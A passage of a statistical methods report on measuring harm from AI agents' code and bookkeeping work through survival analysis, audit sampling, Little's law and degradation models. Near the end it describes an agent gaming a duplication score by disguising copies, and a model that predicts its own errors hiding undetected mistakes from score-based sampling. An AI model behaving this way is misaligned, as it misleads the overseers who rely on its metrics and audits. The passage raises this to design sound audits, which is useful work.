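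Kidney researchers have evidence that these limits matter. Across 66 randomised trials, a treatment's effect on the time to such a decline was strongly associated with its effect on outcomes such as the need for dialysis or a transplant. Its effect on the average rate of decline over three years also predicted those outcomes very closely. The evidence for code is weaker. Complexity scores had little connection to an agent's later failures in the experiments described earlier, so a limit on complexity would be mostly a matter of judgment. A limit in a contract, such as the largest discrepancy a lender will tolerate, is easier to defend because crossing it has a consequence of its own.

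Where no limit has such backing, analysts can report results for several. Rahman and colleagues knew of no established cutoff for how much of a block of code must change before it counts as rewritten, so they used 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. The hazard ratio between agents and people stayed between 0.80 and 0.86 at all four cutoffs, so their conclusion didn't depend on which one they used. For A and B, reporting two limits would show the reversal. It would also show the slopes, since the level takes 10 weeks to rise from 10 to 20 under A and 20 weeks under B.

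### "Agent Drift" and its median of 73 interactions

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that agents begin to drift after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. Rath counts drift as "detectable" when an agent's score on a stability index falls below a threshold of 0.85. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines 12 measures, including the similarity of the agent's answers over time, the order in which it uses tools, the length of its responses and how often people have to intervene. The agent's first 20 interactions serve as the baseline.

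The study's 847 workflows are simulations, with agents modelled on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it contains no deployment data. The methods section describes the observation windows of up to 18 months as simulated too, although the limitations section refers to them and to data from financial services in a way that could suggest a field study.

Rath also uses two other cutoffs. One requires the index to stay below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions, and the other requires it to stay below 0.70 for more than 100 interactions. In the simulation, the index at first lost 0.08 points per 50 interactions. At that rate, an index starting at 0.94, as the untreated group's did in a separate test of countermeasures, would fall below 0.85 after about 56 interactions, below 0.75 after about 119 and below 0.70 after 150. The choice of cutoff can thus make the same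 simulated decline appear to begin nearly three times as late.

The index also measures change rather than harm. An agent would lose points for finding a better order for its tool calls. In the simulation, drifting systems completed 50.6 percent of their tasks and stable ones 87.3 percent, but this gap depends on the simulation's assumptions. The 12 measures may still be useful for monitoring real agents, but the median of 73 cannot be used to estimate when a real agent will start to do harm.

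### Audits that set the date

Even with a well-chosen limit, people usually learn that the level has reached it only at the next audit, so they don't know exactly when it did. Suppose auditors check safeguards A and B in weeks 13 and 26. They find both levels between 10 and 20 in week 13 and above 20 in week 26. If the limit is 10, they discover both crossings in week 13, and if it is 20, they discover both in week 26. A Kaplan–Meier analysis of those dates would produce identical curves for A and B at either limit.

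Auditing A and B on different schedules can reverse the result. Suppose auditors check B every week but A only in weeks 13 and 26. B reaches the limit of 20 in week 24, and they detect it that week. A reaches the limit in week 18, but they don't detect it until week 26, so A appears to have lasted longer.

The auditors could have avoided both problems by recording each level instead of only whether it was above the limit. In week 13 they would have found 15 for A and 14.5 for B, and in week 26, 28 and 21. Over those 13 weeks, A rose by 13 and B by 6.5, which gives the correct slopes of 1 and 0.5 per week.

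Cancer researchers have studied this effect in *progression-free survival*, the time until a patient's tumour grows beyond a set limit or the patient dies. Growth shows up only on a scan, and trials usually record the scan date as the date of progression. *Impact of the timing of tumor assessments on median progression-free survival* (Samaille, Moreau Bachelard and colleagues, 2021) covers 97 trials, with 14,229 patients in all, in which the control group received no cancer drug. Median progression-free survival in the control group was 2.22 months longer for each additional month before a trial's first scan (confidence interval 1.38 to 3.06).

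Late discovery alone probably can't produce such a large shift. Recording an event at the next inspection delays its recorded time by about half the gap between inspections. *The Replica Set Method is a Robust, Accurate, and High-Throughput Approach*, a study of how to measure worm lifespans, found delays in simulations of half a day with daily checks and a day and a half with checks every three days. If most tumours grow before the first scan, postponing that scan by a month moves the median by a full month. So the expected shift is about half a month to a month.

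The rest probably reflects how doctors plan trials. *The frequency of assessment of progression in randomized oncology clinical trials* reports that trials scanned less often for cancers that progress more slowly, and that researchers choose the schedule with this in mind. For chest cancers, a more uniform group, Samaille and colleagues found a shift of 1.08 months per month of delay, which is close to what timing alone could produce.

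It is less clear whether scan schedules also distort comparisons between treatments. *The Effect of Staging Intervals on Progression-Free Survival in Registration Studies* (Zuellig, Adam et al., 2025) pooled 112 trials that had supported drug approvals in Switzerland. The hazard ratio was 0.58 in trials with scans less than eight weeks apart and 0.48 in the others, so drugs looked more effective in trials with less frequent scans. But the two groups of trials tested different mixes of drugs. Immunotherapies made up 26 of the 51 trials with frequent scans and only 12 of the other 61, and they showed smaller benefits on either schedule (hazard ratios of 0.70 and 0.66). The schedule made no significant difference within any of the three drug classes compared. Much of the overall gap may therefore come from the mix of drugs.

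For agents, this suggests that an audit schedule will shift the recorded dates but will not necessarily spoil a comparison between two safeguards audited on the same days. The comparison between A and B fails because their crossings differ by only four to six weeks, while the audits are 13 weeks apart.

### Using the interval instead of the audit date

If an audit finds the level below the limit in week 13 and above it in week 26, the level crossed the limit at some point between those audits. Statisticians call this *interval censoring*, and their methods for it use the whole interval instead of treating week 26 as the time of the crossing. The best known is Turnbull's estimator, which finds the survivor function that makes the observed intervals most probable.

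*The case against censoring of progression-free survival in cancer clinical trials* reports 10,000 simulated trials in which the true median progression-free survival in the control group was 12.0 months. With scans every two months, using the scan date as the event date gave a median of 13.0 months. The interval method gave a range of 11.0 to 13.0 months, which contains the true value. The hazard ratio between the two groups was 0.70 with either exact dates or scan dates.

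The method can't recover what nobody observed. A and B both have an interval from week 0 to week 13 at a limit of 10, and one from week 13 to week 26 at a limit of 20, so their estimates are still identical. *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time* explains that Turnbull's estimate has defined values only at the boundaries of certain intervals derived from the data. To get a value in between, an analyst has to draw a line between the boundaries.

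Staggering the audits helps more. Suppose the company has many deployments under each safeguard, and audits half of each group in weeks 6 and 19 and the other half in weeks 13 and 26. The week 6 audit finds only B's deployments above a limit of 10, and the week 19 audit finds only A's above a limit of 20. The company does the same number of audits as before but can now tell the safeguards apart at both limits.

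The estimator also assumes that audit timing is unrelated to the level. This assumption fails if managers order audits when staff complain, because they will then check the worst deployments soonest. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* recommends recording both the last clean scan and the first positive one, so that statisticians can use an interval method later if they need it. Auditors can record the last clean audit and the first positive one in the same way, with little extra work.

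### Crossings that later reverse

Unlike a patient's death, reaching a limit can be reversed, because the level can fall again. Suppose two deployments both reach a limit of 10 in week 8. In one, engineers merge the duplicates the next week, and the level drops to 3 and stays there. In the other, nobody does anything, and the level climbs to 40 by the end of the year. A survival analysis treats the two alike because both have an event time of 8 weeks.

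Medical researchers often try to exclude temporary changes by requiring a decline to last. *Assessment of Definitions of Sustained Disease Progression in Relapsing-Remitting Multiple Sclerosis* (Healy, Engler and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 929 patients, whose doctors usually rated their disability every six months on a scale from 0 to 10. Progression counted as sustained if the rating stayed above its starting value by a set amount at two visits in a row. Depending on the amount required, between 15.8 and 42.2 percent of patients met the definition. About half of them later improved enough that they no longer met it.

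Requiring three visits instead of two made little difference, and neither did removing visits during relapses. A change of doctor did not explain the reversals either. Patients with longer follow-up were more likely to reverse, so the true share who reverse is probably higher than Healy and colleagues observed. If a disability rating that has stayed high for six months is so often temporary, two bad code audits in a row are weak evidence of permanent damage, especially since engineers can repair code on purpose.

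*Recurrent-event* methods count every crossing instead of only the first. The usual estimate of the average number of events per deployment by time *t* is

*M*(*t*) = the sum of *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ over all event times up to *t*,

where *d*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ are the same counts as in the Kaplan–Meier formula, except that a deployment stays in *n*ᵢ after an event, because it can have another. Suppose a company follows four deployments for 12 weeks. One crosses the limit in weeks 3, 7 and 10, with repairs in between, another crosses it in week 7, and the other two never do. The estimate is 1/4 + 2/4 + 1/4, or one crossing per deployment. Kaplan–Meier uses only the first crossings and gives a probability of 0.5 of avoiding one.

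The number of times a deployment crosses a harm limit can be a poor measure of how much harm it has. A deployment that engineers keep close to the limit may cross it ten times in a year, while a neglected one crosses it once and stays above it. The neglected deployment has the lower recurrent-event count but far more harm.

Multistate models avoid this by tracking whether a deployment is above or below the limit and estimating the rate at which it crosses in each direction. Analysts can use them to calculate how long a deployment spends above the limit. But if the level rises above the limit and falls again between two audits, nobody sees either crossing. *Nonparametric Estimation of Transition Intensities in Interval‐Censored Markov Multistate Models Without Loops* develops an estimator for periodic inspections, but it excludes loops, so a deployment can never return to an earlier state.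 Models that allow returns usually need further assumptions about the rates, such as that they stay constant. Even then, they do not distinguish a deployment slightly above the limit from one at four times the limit.

### Bad projects that drop out

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that deployments that leave early have the same prospects as those that stay. Companies break this assumption when they rewrite or abandon projects because the code has become bad.

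Suppose a company follows ten deployments for 12 weeks. In week 7 it shuts down the four with the most duplicated code, each of which would have reached the limit a week later. Only one of the remaining six reaches the limit, in week 10. If the analyst treats the four as censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still below the limit at week 12 is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Had the company kept all ten running, five would have reached the limit and the correct figure would have been 0.50, so shutting down the worst deployments makes the agent look safer than it is.

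Cancer trials have the same difficulty when patients have surgery or change treatment before their tumour has visibly grown. *Are Quality of Randomized Clinical Trials and ESMO-Magnitude of Clinical Benefit Scale*, a paper on evidence for drug approval, lists both as cases where the assumption behind censoring may fail. It favours a "treatment policy" approach, where researchers record how each patient is doing at the end of the trial, whatever happened in between. A company could keep measuring a program after people have rewritten it, but the results would then reflect the combined effect of the agent and the rewrite.

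Statisticians can also count a shutdown as an event. In the example, this gives 0.6 after week 7 and 0.6 × 5/6, or 0.50, after week 10, which happens to be the right answer. It would have been too low if the company had closed two of the four for lack of money, so someone has to record the reason for every shutdown. Another option is to give extra weight to deployments that stayed in the study and had similar levels to the ones that left. This doesn't work if the company shut down every badly degraded deployment, because none would be left to weight.

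Projects can also drop out before a study starts. Rahman and colleagues excluded projects that were archived, had no release, or had only one contributor. This makes sense for a study of active software, but it removes many abandoned projects. Including them would cause a different problem, because nobody edits an abandoned program and all of its code would seem to survive.

### Events of very different sizes

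A survival curve falls by the same amount for a $50 error as for a $500,000 one. If two safeguards each have one incident in ten deployments, both in week 6, their curves are identical whatever the incidents cost.

Rahman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, and nobody ever changes those lines. The share of code modified is 91 percent if every line counts equally, but 1 percent if every pull request does.

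In the real data, the choice of weighting reversed the comparison between the agent Devin and people. When each pull request had equal weight, 38.0 percent of the lines Devin wrote were modified, compared with 34.5 percent for people. When each line had equal weight, the figures were 23.6 and 30.1 percent. A single pull request accounted for 41.6 percent of Devin's lines. Without the pull-request weighting, the overall hazard ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.20, which includes 1 (no difference). Adding third-party and automatically generated files raised the unweighted share of human lines modified from 30.1 to 50.3 percent, because regenerating a file counts as changing every line in it.

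The right weighting depends on the question. Rahman and colleagues wanted to describe a typical pull request, so they weighted all pull requests equally. Measuring total harm requires giving large changes more weight, and a few of them can then determine the result. Analysts can also draw separate curves for minor and serious incidents, or replace the number of events with their cost in the formula for recurrent events. The formula then gives the average accumulated cost per deployment, which is usually what a company wants to know. But it requires a date and a cost for every harmful action, and a company that has both can add up the costs directly.

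### Where survival methods still work

Survival methods remain a good choice for individual defects if a tool can detect when each one began and ended. If an automatic checker first reports a missing timeout after a commit on 3 March and stops reporting it after a commit on 20 May, the defect lasted 78 days. A defect still present when the study ends is censored, and Kaplan–Meier handles it correctly. Such an analysis can show how long security problems last compared with unused variables, or whether a new review rule has reduced how long defects last. Somebody still has to check whether a vanished defect was corrected or only moved, as with the flaws Liu and colleagues tracked.

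Rahman and colleagues applied survival analysis to 648,959 lines of code. Version histories gave them a start date for each line, and an end date for those that a later commit had changed. They used a Cox model, which lets the hazard vary freely over time and estimates how much a given factor multiplies it. Because some projects change their code far more often than others, they gave each project its own underlying hazard, so the model compared agents' lines only with people's lines in the same project.

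They also found that one hazard ratio did not describe the whole period. The ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from then until day 90 and 0.65 afterwards. Agents' code was therefore no more likely than people's to need changes soon after it was merged, although this had been the main worry. The later advantage is less certain because Copilot and Codex, which accounted for most of it, joined these projects later than the human authors did. When the researchers compared code merged in the same project and month, the ratio for the group containing those two agents was 0.96, with a wide interval of 0.74 to 1.24. All the pull requests date from before August 2025, so the agents behind them are no longer current.

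Whether a line has been modified doesn't establish whether it is defective, because people also change working code and some defects go unnoticed. To look for hidden defects, Rahman and colleagues sorted the later commits by purpose. Bug fixes made up 35.6 percent of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5 percent of those that changed people's. This small difference gives little reason to think that agents' code lasted longer only because its bugs took longer to surface. It also doesn't show how the level of duplication changed, because a redundant function can go untouched for years.

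Survival methods also suit experiments in which the event ends the run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one point and stop, or keep waiting for two points at the end. Across 84,540 runs with eight older or smaller models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, agents took the one point in 14,025.

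Most of the problems described above do not arise here. Taking the point has an exact date and the agent can't undo it. Every event is worth the same, and observation of the other runs ends at step 20 for a reason unrelated to how the agent was doing. Bogdanov and colleagues could therefore estimate the hazard *h* at each step *t* with the model

log(*h*/(1 − *h*)) = *α*ₜ + the effects of the model and the test conditions,

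where *α*ₜ is a separate baseline for every step, so the risk can rise or fall freely during a run.

Agents that gave in early offered different reasons from those that gave in late, a difference that a final success rate would have hidden. Among agents that gave in during the first six steps, 42.6 percent cited an impulse or craving, compared with 16.0 percent of those that gave in during the last six. In the later group, 42.4 percent argued from costs and benefits. The models wrote these explanations, which may not be the real causes. A developer could still use the hazard to see whether a change to the instructions prevents early lapses, late ones or both.

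## Measuring the level of harm directly

If a company can measure how much harm is present at regular intervals, it does not need to choose an event. The same few calculations work for duplicated code, wrong records and misstated accounts. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless they have a cited source.

### The balance equation

From one week to the next, the level changes only through what comes in and what goes out:

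next week's level = this week's level + harm added − harm repaired.

Suppose a program has 600 duplicate functions on Monday. If agents add 40 during the week and engineers merge 25, it has 615 the following Monday. Anyone who knows three of these four numbers can work out the fourth. If the team counts 600 and then 615, and the version history shows 40 additions, then 25 duplicates have gone, whether or not anyone recorded the repairs. If the engineers noted only 18 merges, either the other seven disappeared in some other way, perhaps when someone deleted an old file, or one of the counts is wrong.

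The equation does not show how long each duplicate lasted. Liu and colleagues point out that a flaw developers fix quickly does much less harm than one that stays for months.

### How long each piece of harm stays

When engineers repair as much each week as agents add, the level stops changing. Where it settles depends on how long each piece of harm stays. The rule for this, Little's law, comes from the study of queues. According to Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. For harm, this becomes

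average level = inflow × average time to removal.

If agents add 40 duplicates a week and each lasts 25 weeks on average, about 1,000 are present at any time.

The proof is short. Suppose three duplicates appear during a ten-week period and stay for 2, 3 and 5 weeks. Adding up the number present in each week gives 10, because a duplicate that stays for five weeks enters the sum five times. Dividing this total by ten weeks gives an average level of 1. Dividing the same total by three duplicates gives an average stay of 3.33 weeks. The inflow is 0.3 a week, and 0.3 × 3.33 = 1. In general, if *A* is the total, *T* the length of the period and *N* the number of arrivals,

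*A*/*T* = (*N*/*T*) × (*A*/*N*).

Little shows that this is exact over any finite period, even if the inflow varies or the system is never empty. But the equation describes the past, and using it to forecast also requires the inflow and the average stay to remain the same. The average stay is easy to misread when harm is still present at the end of the period. Suppose agents add 20 duplicates a week for 50 weeks and nobody removes any. The average level is 500, and each duplicate has spent an average of 25 weeks in the program, so the equation holds. The level, however, has reached 1,000 and is still rising. The 25 weeks are only the average time observed so far, and the time to removal is unknown.

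Survival methods are useful because they can treat duplicates that are still present as censored. The average time to removal is the area under the survivor function. If that curve is well above zero when the study ends, the average is unknown, and a few permanent duplicates can matter more than all the others. If 95 percent of duplicates disappear within ten weeks and the rest are permanent, two of the 40 that arrive each week will stay, so the level keeps rising by 104 a year.

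Even a level that will eventually settle can keep rising for months. If engineers remove 4 percent of the existing duplicates each week, a duplicate remains for 25 weeks on average. If the agent adds 40 duplicates a week, starting from zero, the balance equation gives 40 after one week, 78 after two, about 640 after 25 and 870 after 50. A team watching the count rise all year might conclude that the agent was getting worse, although neither the inflow nor the rate of repair had changed.

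A safeguard can also reduce the inflow without lowering the level. If it halves the inflow from 40 duplicates a week to 20, but each duplicate then lasts 50 weeks instead of 25, the level stays at 1,000. This could happen if the engineers who used to merge duplicates now spend that time on extra reviews.

Something similar can happen even if engineers do as much repair work as before. Little's law holds separately for each type of item. Suppose 20 of the 40 weekly duplicates are obvious and last 5 weeks, while the other 20 are hard to spot and last 45. The program then holds 100 obvious duplicates and 900 that are hard to spot. A check that blocks every obvious duplicate halves the inflow but lowers the level by only 10 percent, to 900. A team that counted only the blocked duplicates would greatly overestimate how much the check reduced the level.

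### The total burden over time

The area under the level curve accounts for how long the harm has been present, which a single reading of the level does not show. If the number of duplicates rises evenly from 0 to 1,000 over 50 weeks, the area is a triangle of ½ × 50 × 1,000 = 25,000 item-weeks, where an item-week is one duplicate present for one week. If each duplicate costs the team $2 a week in extra work, the total cost is $50,000.

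If all 1,000 duplicates had arrived at the start, the final level would have been the same, but the area would have been 50,000 item-weeks. The area also distinguishes the two deployments in the earlier example, which both reached a limit of 10 in week 8. In the remaining 44 weeks of the year, the repaired deployment spent about one week at 10 and 43 weeks at 3, for a total of 139 item-weeks. If the neglected deployment climbed evenly to 40, it accumulated 1,100 item-weeks.

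Auditors usually have only a few readings, so they need to estimate the curve between them. *The mixed-meal tolerance test as an appetite assay*, a paper on measuring appetite after a test meal, recommends the trapezoidal rule for this. The rule multiplies the average of each two neighbouring readings by the time between them and adds the results. For readings of 200, 600 and 800 duplicates in weeks 0, 20 and 50, the area under the curve is 400 × 20 + 700 × 30 = 29,000 duplicate-weeks. Dividing by 50 weeks gives an average level of 580 duplicates, which is easier to compare across periods of different lengths.

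The total area does not adjust for the starting level. If the first 200 duplicates were there before the agent arrived and would have stayed anyway, they account for 200 × 50 = 10,000 item-weeks, and the agent is responsible for the other 19,000.

A fixed price per item-week assumes that every duplicate costs the same every week. *Little's Law and Related Results* (Wolff, 2011) covers an extension, *H* = *λG*, that does not need this assumption. For harm, *λ* is the inflow, *G* is the average cost of an item over its whole stay, and *H* is the average cost per week. If a duplicate costs $50 on average before someone removes it, an inflow of 40 a week costs $2,000 a week in the long run. The $50 average could come from small weekly costs or from a rare, expensive bug.

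The expected harm per copy may also depend on how many copies there are. In the earlier sales tax example, twenty additional copies were only about nine times as likely as one to leave an outdated version behind, so assigning the same harm to every copy would overstate the risk from large groups.

### Choosing between level, slope and area

The two safeguards from the discussion of limits show how these measures can give different results. The level after *t* weeks was 2 + *t* under safeguard A and 8 + 0.5*t* under safeguard B.

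| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per week | 1 | 0.5 |
| Level in week 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Area up to week 12 | 96 | 132 |
| Level in week 24 | 26 | 20 |
| Area up to week 24 | 336 | 336 |
| Level in week 52 | 54 | 34 |
| Area up to week 52 | 1,456 | 1,092 |

B has the lower slope from the start and the lower level of harm after week 12, but its total harm stays higher than A's until week 24. For a project that ends after 20 weeks, A therefore causes less total harm, even though B leaves the program in better condition.

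Someone about to buy the program or clean it up should look at the level, because they will have to deal with it. The level also matters on a date when a lender will check the accounts. The slope is more useful for deciding whether an agent should keep working, since the existing harm will remain either way. The area is the best basis for estimating what the harm has cost so far, or for comparing whole projects.

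The slope requires the most accurate counts because it is calculated from the difference between two levels. If each count can be wrong by 50 in either direction, a slope calculated from two counts ten weeks apart can be wrong by 10 a week, which would be a serious error if the true slope were 15.

### Reconciliation and planted records

The most direct way to measure the level of harm in a ledger is to reconcile every entry, for example against bank statements. Comparing only the totals takes less work but can hide errors. If one payment is $500 too high and another is $500 too low, the totals agree, although two entries are wrong and $1,000 is misstated. The net difference is enough if the company only wants to know how much cash it has, but to judge the quality of an agent's work, the company has to compare individual entries.

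When no independent source exists, a company can plant records whose correct values it knows and check them after the agent has worked on them. As with the round trips in DELEGATE-52, the company doesn't need to know the correct values for the real records. Suppose it mixes 200 planted customer records with 20,000 real ones, and the agent spoils three of the 200. If the agent treats all records alike, it has also spoiled about 1.5 percent of the real ones, or 300. Because this estimate is based on only three spoiled records, its 95 percent interval is wide, from about 60 to 860.

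Planted errors can also show how much the auditors miss. If auditors find 40 of 50 planted errors and 120 real ones, their detection rate is about 80 percent, so there are about 150 real errors in total. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone gives a range of about 135 to 180 for that total.

Both calculations depend on the planted records being typical. If they are neater than real records, the agent will probably make fewer mistakes on them, and if the planted errors are too obvious, the auditors will seem better at catching errors than they are. Staff must also keep the planted records out of normal business, since paying a fake invoice, for example, would create a new loss.

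### Sampling a ledger by value

Checking every entry often takes too much work, so auditors check a random sample. This is straightforward when errors are common. If a program has 10,000 functions and 20 of 200 chosen at random duplicate others, then about 1,000 functions in the whole program do, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 660 to 1,490.

Accounting errors are often rare. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a US National Research Council report, cites a study of 55 sets of receivables (records of money that customers owe). The median error rate was 2.4 percent, even though the researchers had chosen sets with many errors. At that rate, about 9 percent of random samples of 100 entries would contain no errors. The usual confidence interval is based on how much the errors in the sample vary. A sample without errors has no variation, so the interval has zero width, as if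 the auditor had proved the whole ledger correct.

Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells worked with the statistician Frederick Stephan in the early 1960s to develop a procedure that gives a reasonable bound even when a sample contains no errors. It was one of the first forms of *monetary-unit sampling*, in which auditors sample individual dollars and check the entry that contains each one. This makes a $5,000 entry ten times as likely to be in the sample as a $500 entry. In the receivables data, larger entries were also more likely to be wrong, so the median error rate was 4.0 percent for sampled dollars. At that rate, fewer than 2 percent of samples of 100 would be free of errors.

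The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017) describes a simple version of the method. Suppose a ledger has a recorded value of $1,000,000 and the auditors want to sample 100 of those dollars. The sampling interval is $1,000,000/100 = $10,000. They shuffle the entries, pick a random starting point within the first $10,000, such as dollar 3,700, and continue with dollars 13,700, 23,700 and so on. Every entry above $10,000 is certain to be sampled. The auditors check those entries separately and add up their errors, so for simplicity this example assumes the ledger has no entries above $10,000.

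The auditors calculate each sampled entry's error as a share of its recorded value. An entry recorded as $500 that should be $400 is overstated by 20 percent. The table shows the 95 percent upper bound on the ledger's total overstatement for a sample with no errors and for one with only this error.

| | No errors | One entry overstated by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated error | $0 | $10,000 × 0.20 = $2,000 |
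| Basic allowance for chance | $10,000 × 3.00 = $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Extra allowance for the error found | $0 | (4.74 − 3.00 − 1) × $2,000 = $1,480 |
| Upper bound | $30,000 | $33,480 |

The factors 3.00 and 4.74, for samples with no errors and one error, come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. If samples of this size contained three wrong dollars on average, the chance of drawing none would be exp(−3), or about 5 percent. This is the rule of three again, but here it puts an upper limit on the level itself, because auditors have checked the recorded amounts.

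The bound is much higher than the estimate because 100 dollars is a small sample. Suppose the company can tolerate an error of 2 percent of the ledger, the European Commission's usual maximum, which here is $20,000. An estimate above $20,000 would show that the ledger has too much error, and a bound below $20,000 would show that it is acceptable. With an estimate of $2,000 and a bound of $33,480, the audit is inconclusive.

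If the auditors expect no errors, they need $1,000,000 × 3.00/$20,000 = 150 sampled dollars to get the bound down to $20,000. If they expect an error of $2,000, under the guidance they multiply it by a safety factor of 1.6 and subtract the result from the tolerable error of $20,000, which raises the sample to 179. Lowering the confidence level to 60 percent reduces the factor for a sample with no errors from 3.00 to 0.92, so the bound from a sample of 100 dollars falls from $30,000 to $9,200.

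The Commission calls this version conservative because it usually requires larger samples and gives higher bounds than more exact formulas. It is suitable only if errors are rare. It also assumes that no entry is overstated by more than its full value, and it is poor at finding omissions. If an agent fails to record a bill, auditors can't find it by sampling dollars from the ledger. They would have to start from an independent list, such as suppliers' invoices, and look for each item in the ledger.

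An agent may repeat the same mistake, which calls for a different approach. If a sampled entry is wrong because the agent used an outdated exchange rate, auditors following the Commission's guidance would find every entry that could have the same fault and add up the actual errors. They would then use the sample to project only the remaining, random errors. A good log of the agent's actions would make the search for repeated errors much easier.

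The bound covers only the risk that the sample is unrepresentative. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard for audit sampling, separates this from risks unrelated to sampling, such as an auditor looking at a wrong entry and accepting it. A larger sample would not reduce that risk, but planting errors could show how often it happens.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

With monetary-unit sampling, auditors choose the sample size in advance. If they instead recalculated the bound after every entry and stopped as soon as it looked good, they would have more chances to get a favourable result by luck, and a bound designed for one calculation would no longer have 95 percent confidence.

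Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, developed a method that remains valid however often the auditor looks. It estimates the misstated share of the ledger's value,

*m*\* = *π*₁*f*₁ + *π*₂*f*₂ + … + *π*ₙ*f*ₙ,

where *π* is an entry's share of the total recorded value and *f* is its error as a fraction of its own recorded value, regardless of direction. If a ledger has a correct entry of $400 and an entry of $600 that should be $540, *m*\* is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent. The auditor chooses a width *ε* and a risk *δ*, and stops when the method produces an interval no wider than *ε*. The interval contains *m*\* with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*.

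The auditor treats each possible value of *m*\* as a claim and bets against it. For example, one claim is that 10 percent of the ledger's value is misstated. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and draws entries at random, with each entry's chance of being drawn proportional to its value. One allowed bet multiplies the stake by 1.1 if the first entry is correct and by 0.1 if it is entirely wrong. If a tenth of the money is in entirely wrong entries and the rest is correct, the stake after this bet averages 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the bet is fair.

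When a claim is true, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. This holds for the whole audit, so the auditor can check the stake after every entry. After 32 correct entries in a row, the stake is 1.1³², or about 21, and the auditor can reject the claim of 10 percent. The auditor tests every value between 0 and 100 percent this way, and the values not rejected form an interval.

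Auditors never check the same entry twice, so their checks also set limits on the misstated share that are certain. If they have checked entries worth 70 percent of the ledger and found errors worth 1 percent of it, the misstated share must be between 1 and 31 percent. The method combines these limits with the results of the bets.

Shekhar and colleagues tested the method mainly in simulations, in which large transactions were typically 10 to 1,000 times the size of small ones. Sampling by value required far fewer checks than giving every transaction the same chance of being checked. Without the limits that are certain to hold, equal-chance sampling required checking every transaction to reach an *ε* of 0.05.

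The method can also use an AI system's prediction of how wrong each entry is. If the predictions are known to be accurate within a fixed margin, auditors can sample each entry in proportion to its value multiplied by its predicted error. In the simulations, predictions within 10 percent of the true error reduced the number of checks. If the accuracy of the predictions is unknown, auditors can keep sampling by value and use the predictions only to correct the estimate. The correction grows as the predictions are found to correlate with the audit results and shrinks if they don't.

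This second option is safer for checking an agent's work, because if the same model both kept the accounts and predicted the errors, it could give a score of zero to mistakes it failed to detect. Sampling by score would never select those entries, but sampling by value still could. In either case, a person has to determine the correct value of every sampled entry, and the interval is only as reliable as those checks.

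### Faulty references, audit costs and targets

An independent source can be wrong too. Suppose a company compares its customer addresses with a directory that is a year old. If addresses go out of date at the rate of 0.1 a year used earlier, about 950 of 10,000 directory entries will be wrong, so perfect company records would still appear to contain about 950 errors. That count would rise every month as the directory aged, even if the agent made no mistakes. To separate the directory's errors from the company's, auditors could contact a random sample of the customers whose addresses differ and ask which one is correct.

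The opposite problem occurs when the reference contains the same errors as the records. If an agent maintains both the stock list and the ledger, it may copy a wrong quantity from one to the other. Comparing the two then shows no difference, and only counting the goods would reveal the mistake. A program's design usually has no reference version, so teams have to rely on tests and on indicators such as duplicated code, whose link to later failures is uncertain.

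Audits also take time. At 15 minutes per check, 100 checks take 25 hours and the 150 needed for a $20,000 bound take 37.5 hours. The extra work is worthwhile if it could change a decision, such as whether to keep using the agent. If the sample contains no errors, doubling the number of checks halves the upper bound. For a common error, halving the width of the estimate's interval takes about four times as many checks.

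Finally, an indicator can improve without any reduction in harm if people or agents start trying to improve the indicator itself. An agent told to lower a duplication score might rename variables and reorder lines until the detector no longer flags the copies. The score would fall, but a programmer would still have to edit every copy when a rule changed. Deleting duplicates that nobody uses would also lower the score, with little benefit.

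Random audits can reveal when a score improves but the harm it measures does not, if the agent cannot predict which parts of its work people will examine. Suppose the duplication score falls by half over six months, but engineers who read 200 random functions each time find 20 duplicates at the start and 19 at the end. A sample of that size could easily miss a small improvement, but if duplication had halved, the engineers would have expected to find about ten at the end.

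## Modelling the path of harm and the time it takes to reach a limit

A company that audits a program every month may want to know when the harm will reach some limit, such as the largest discrepancy a lender will tolerate. Engineers have a similar problem with products that wear out over decades, because few of them fail during a test of a few months. In *degradation analysis*, engineers measure each product's wear at several times, fit a curve to the measurements, and calculate when the curve will reach a limit. The examples below use invented numbers.

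### From fitted paths to crossing times

The usual starting point is the general path model, which Lu and Meeker set out in 1993. For unit *i* at its *j*th inspection,

*y*ᵢⱼ = *D*(*t*ᵢⱼ, *b*ᵢ) + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *y*ᵢⱼ is the measured level, *t*ᵢⱼ is the time of the inspection, *D* is the unit's true path and *e*ᵢⱼ is the measurement error. The coefficients *b*ᵢ differ from unit to unit. For a straight line, they are the unit's starting level and its slope. The analyst assumes that the coefficients follow some distribution, often a normal one, and estimates it from all the measurements together.

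Crossing a threshold in code or accounts is a *soft failure*, which occurs when the level reaches a limit that someone has chosen. A fluorescent tube, for example, can be defined as failed when it has dimmed to 60 percent of its original output. Meeker, Escobar and Lu (1999), in *Accelerated Degradation Tests*, call this definition somewhat arbitrary because the tube still works. They contrast soft failures with *hard failures*, such as a light bulb burning out, where the amount of wear at failure varies from bulb to bulb.

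Suppose five deployments of an agent all start at a level of 2, and the limit is 20. Auditors follow them for eight weeks and find that each level rises in a straight line.

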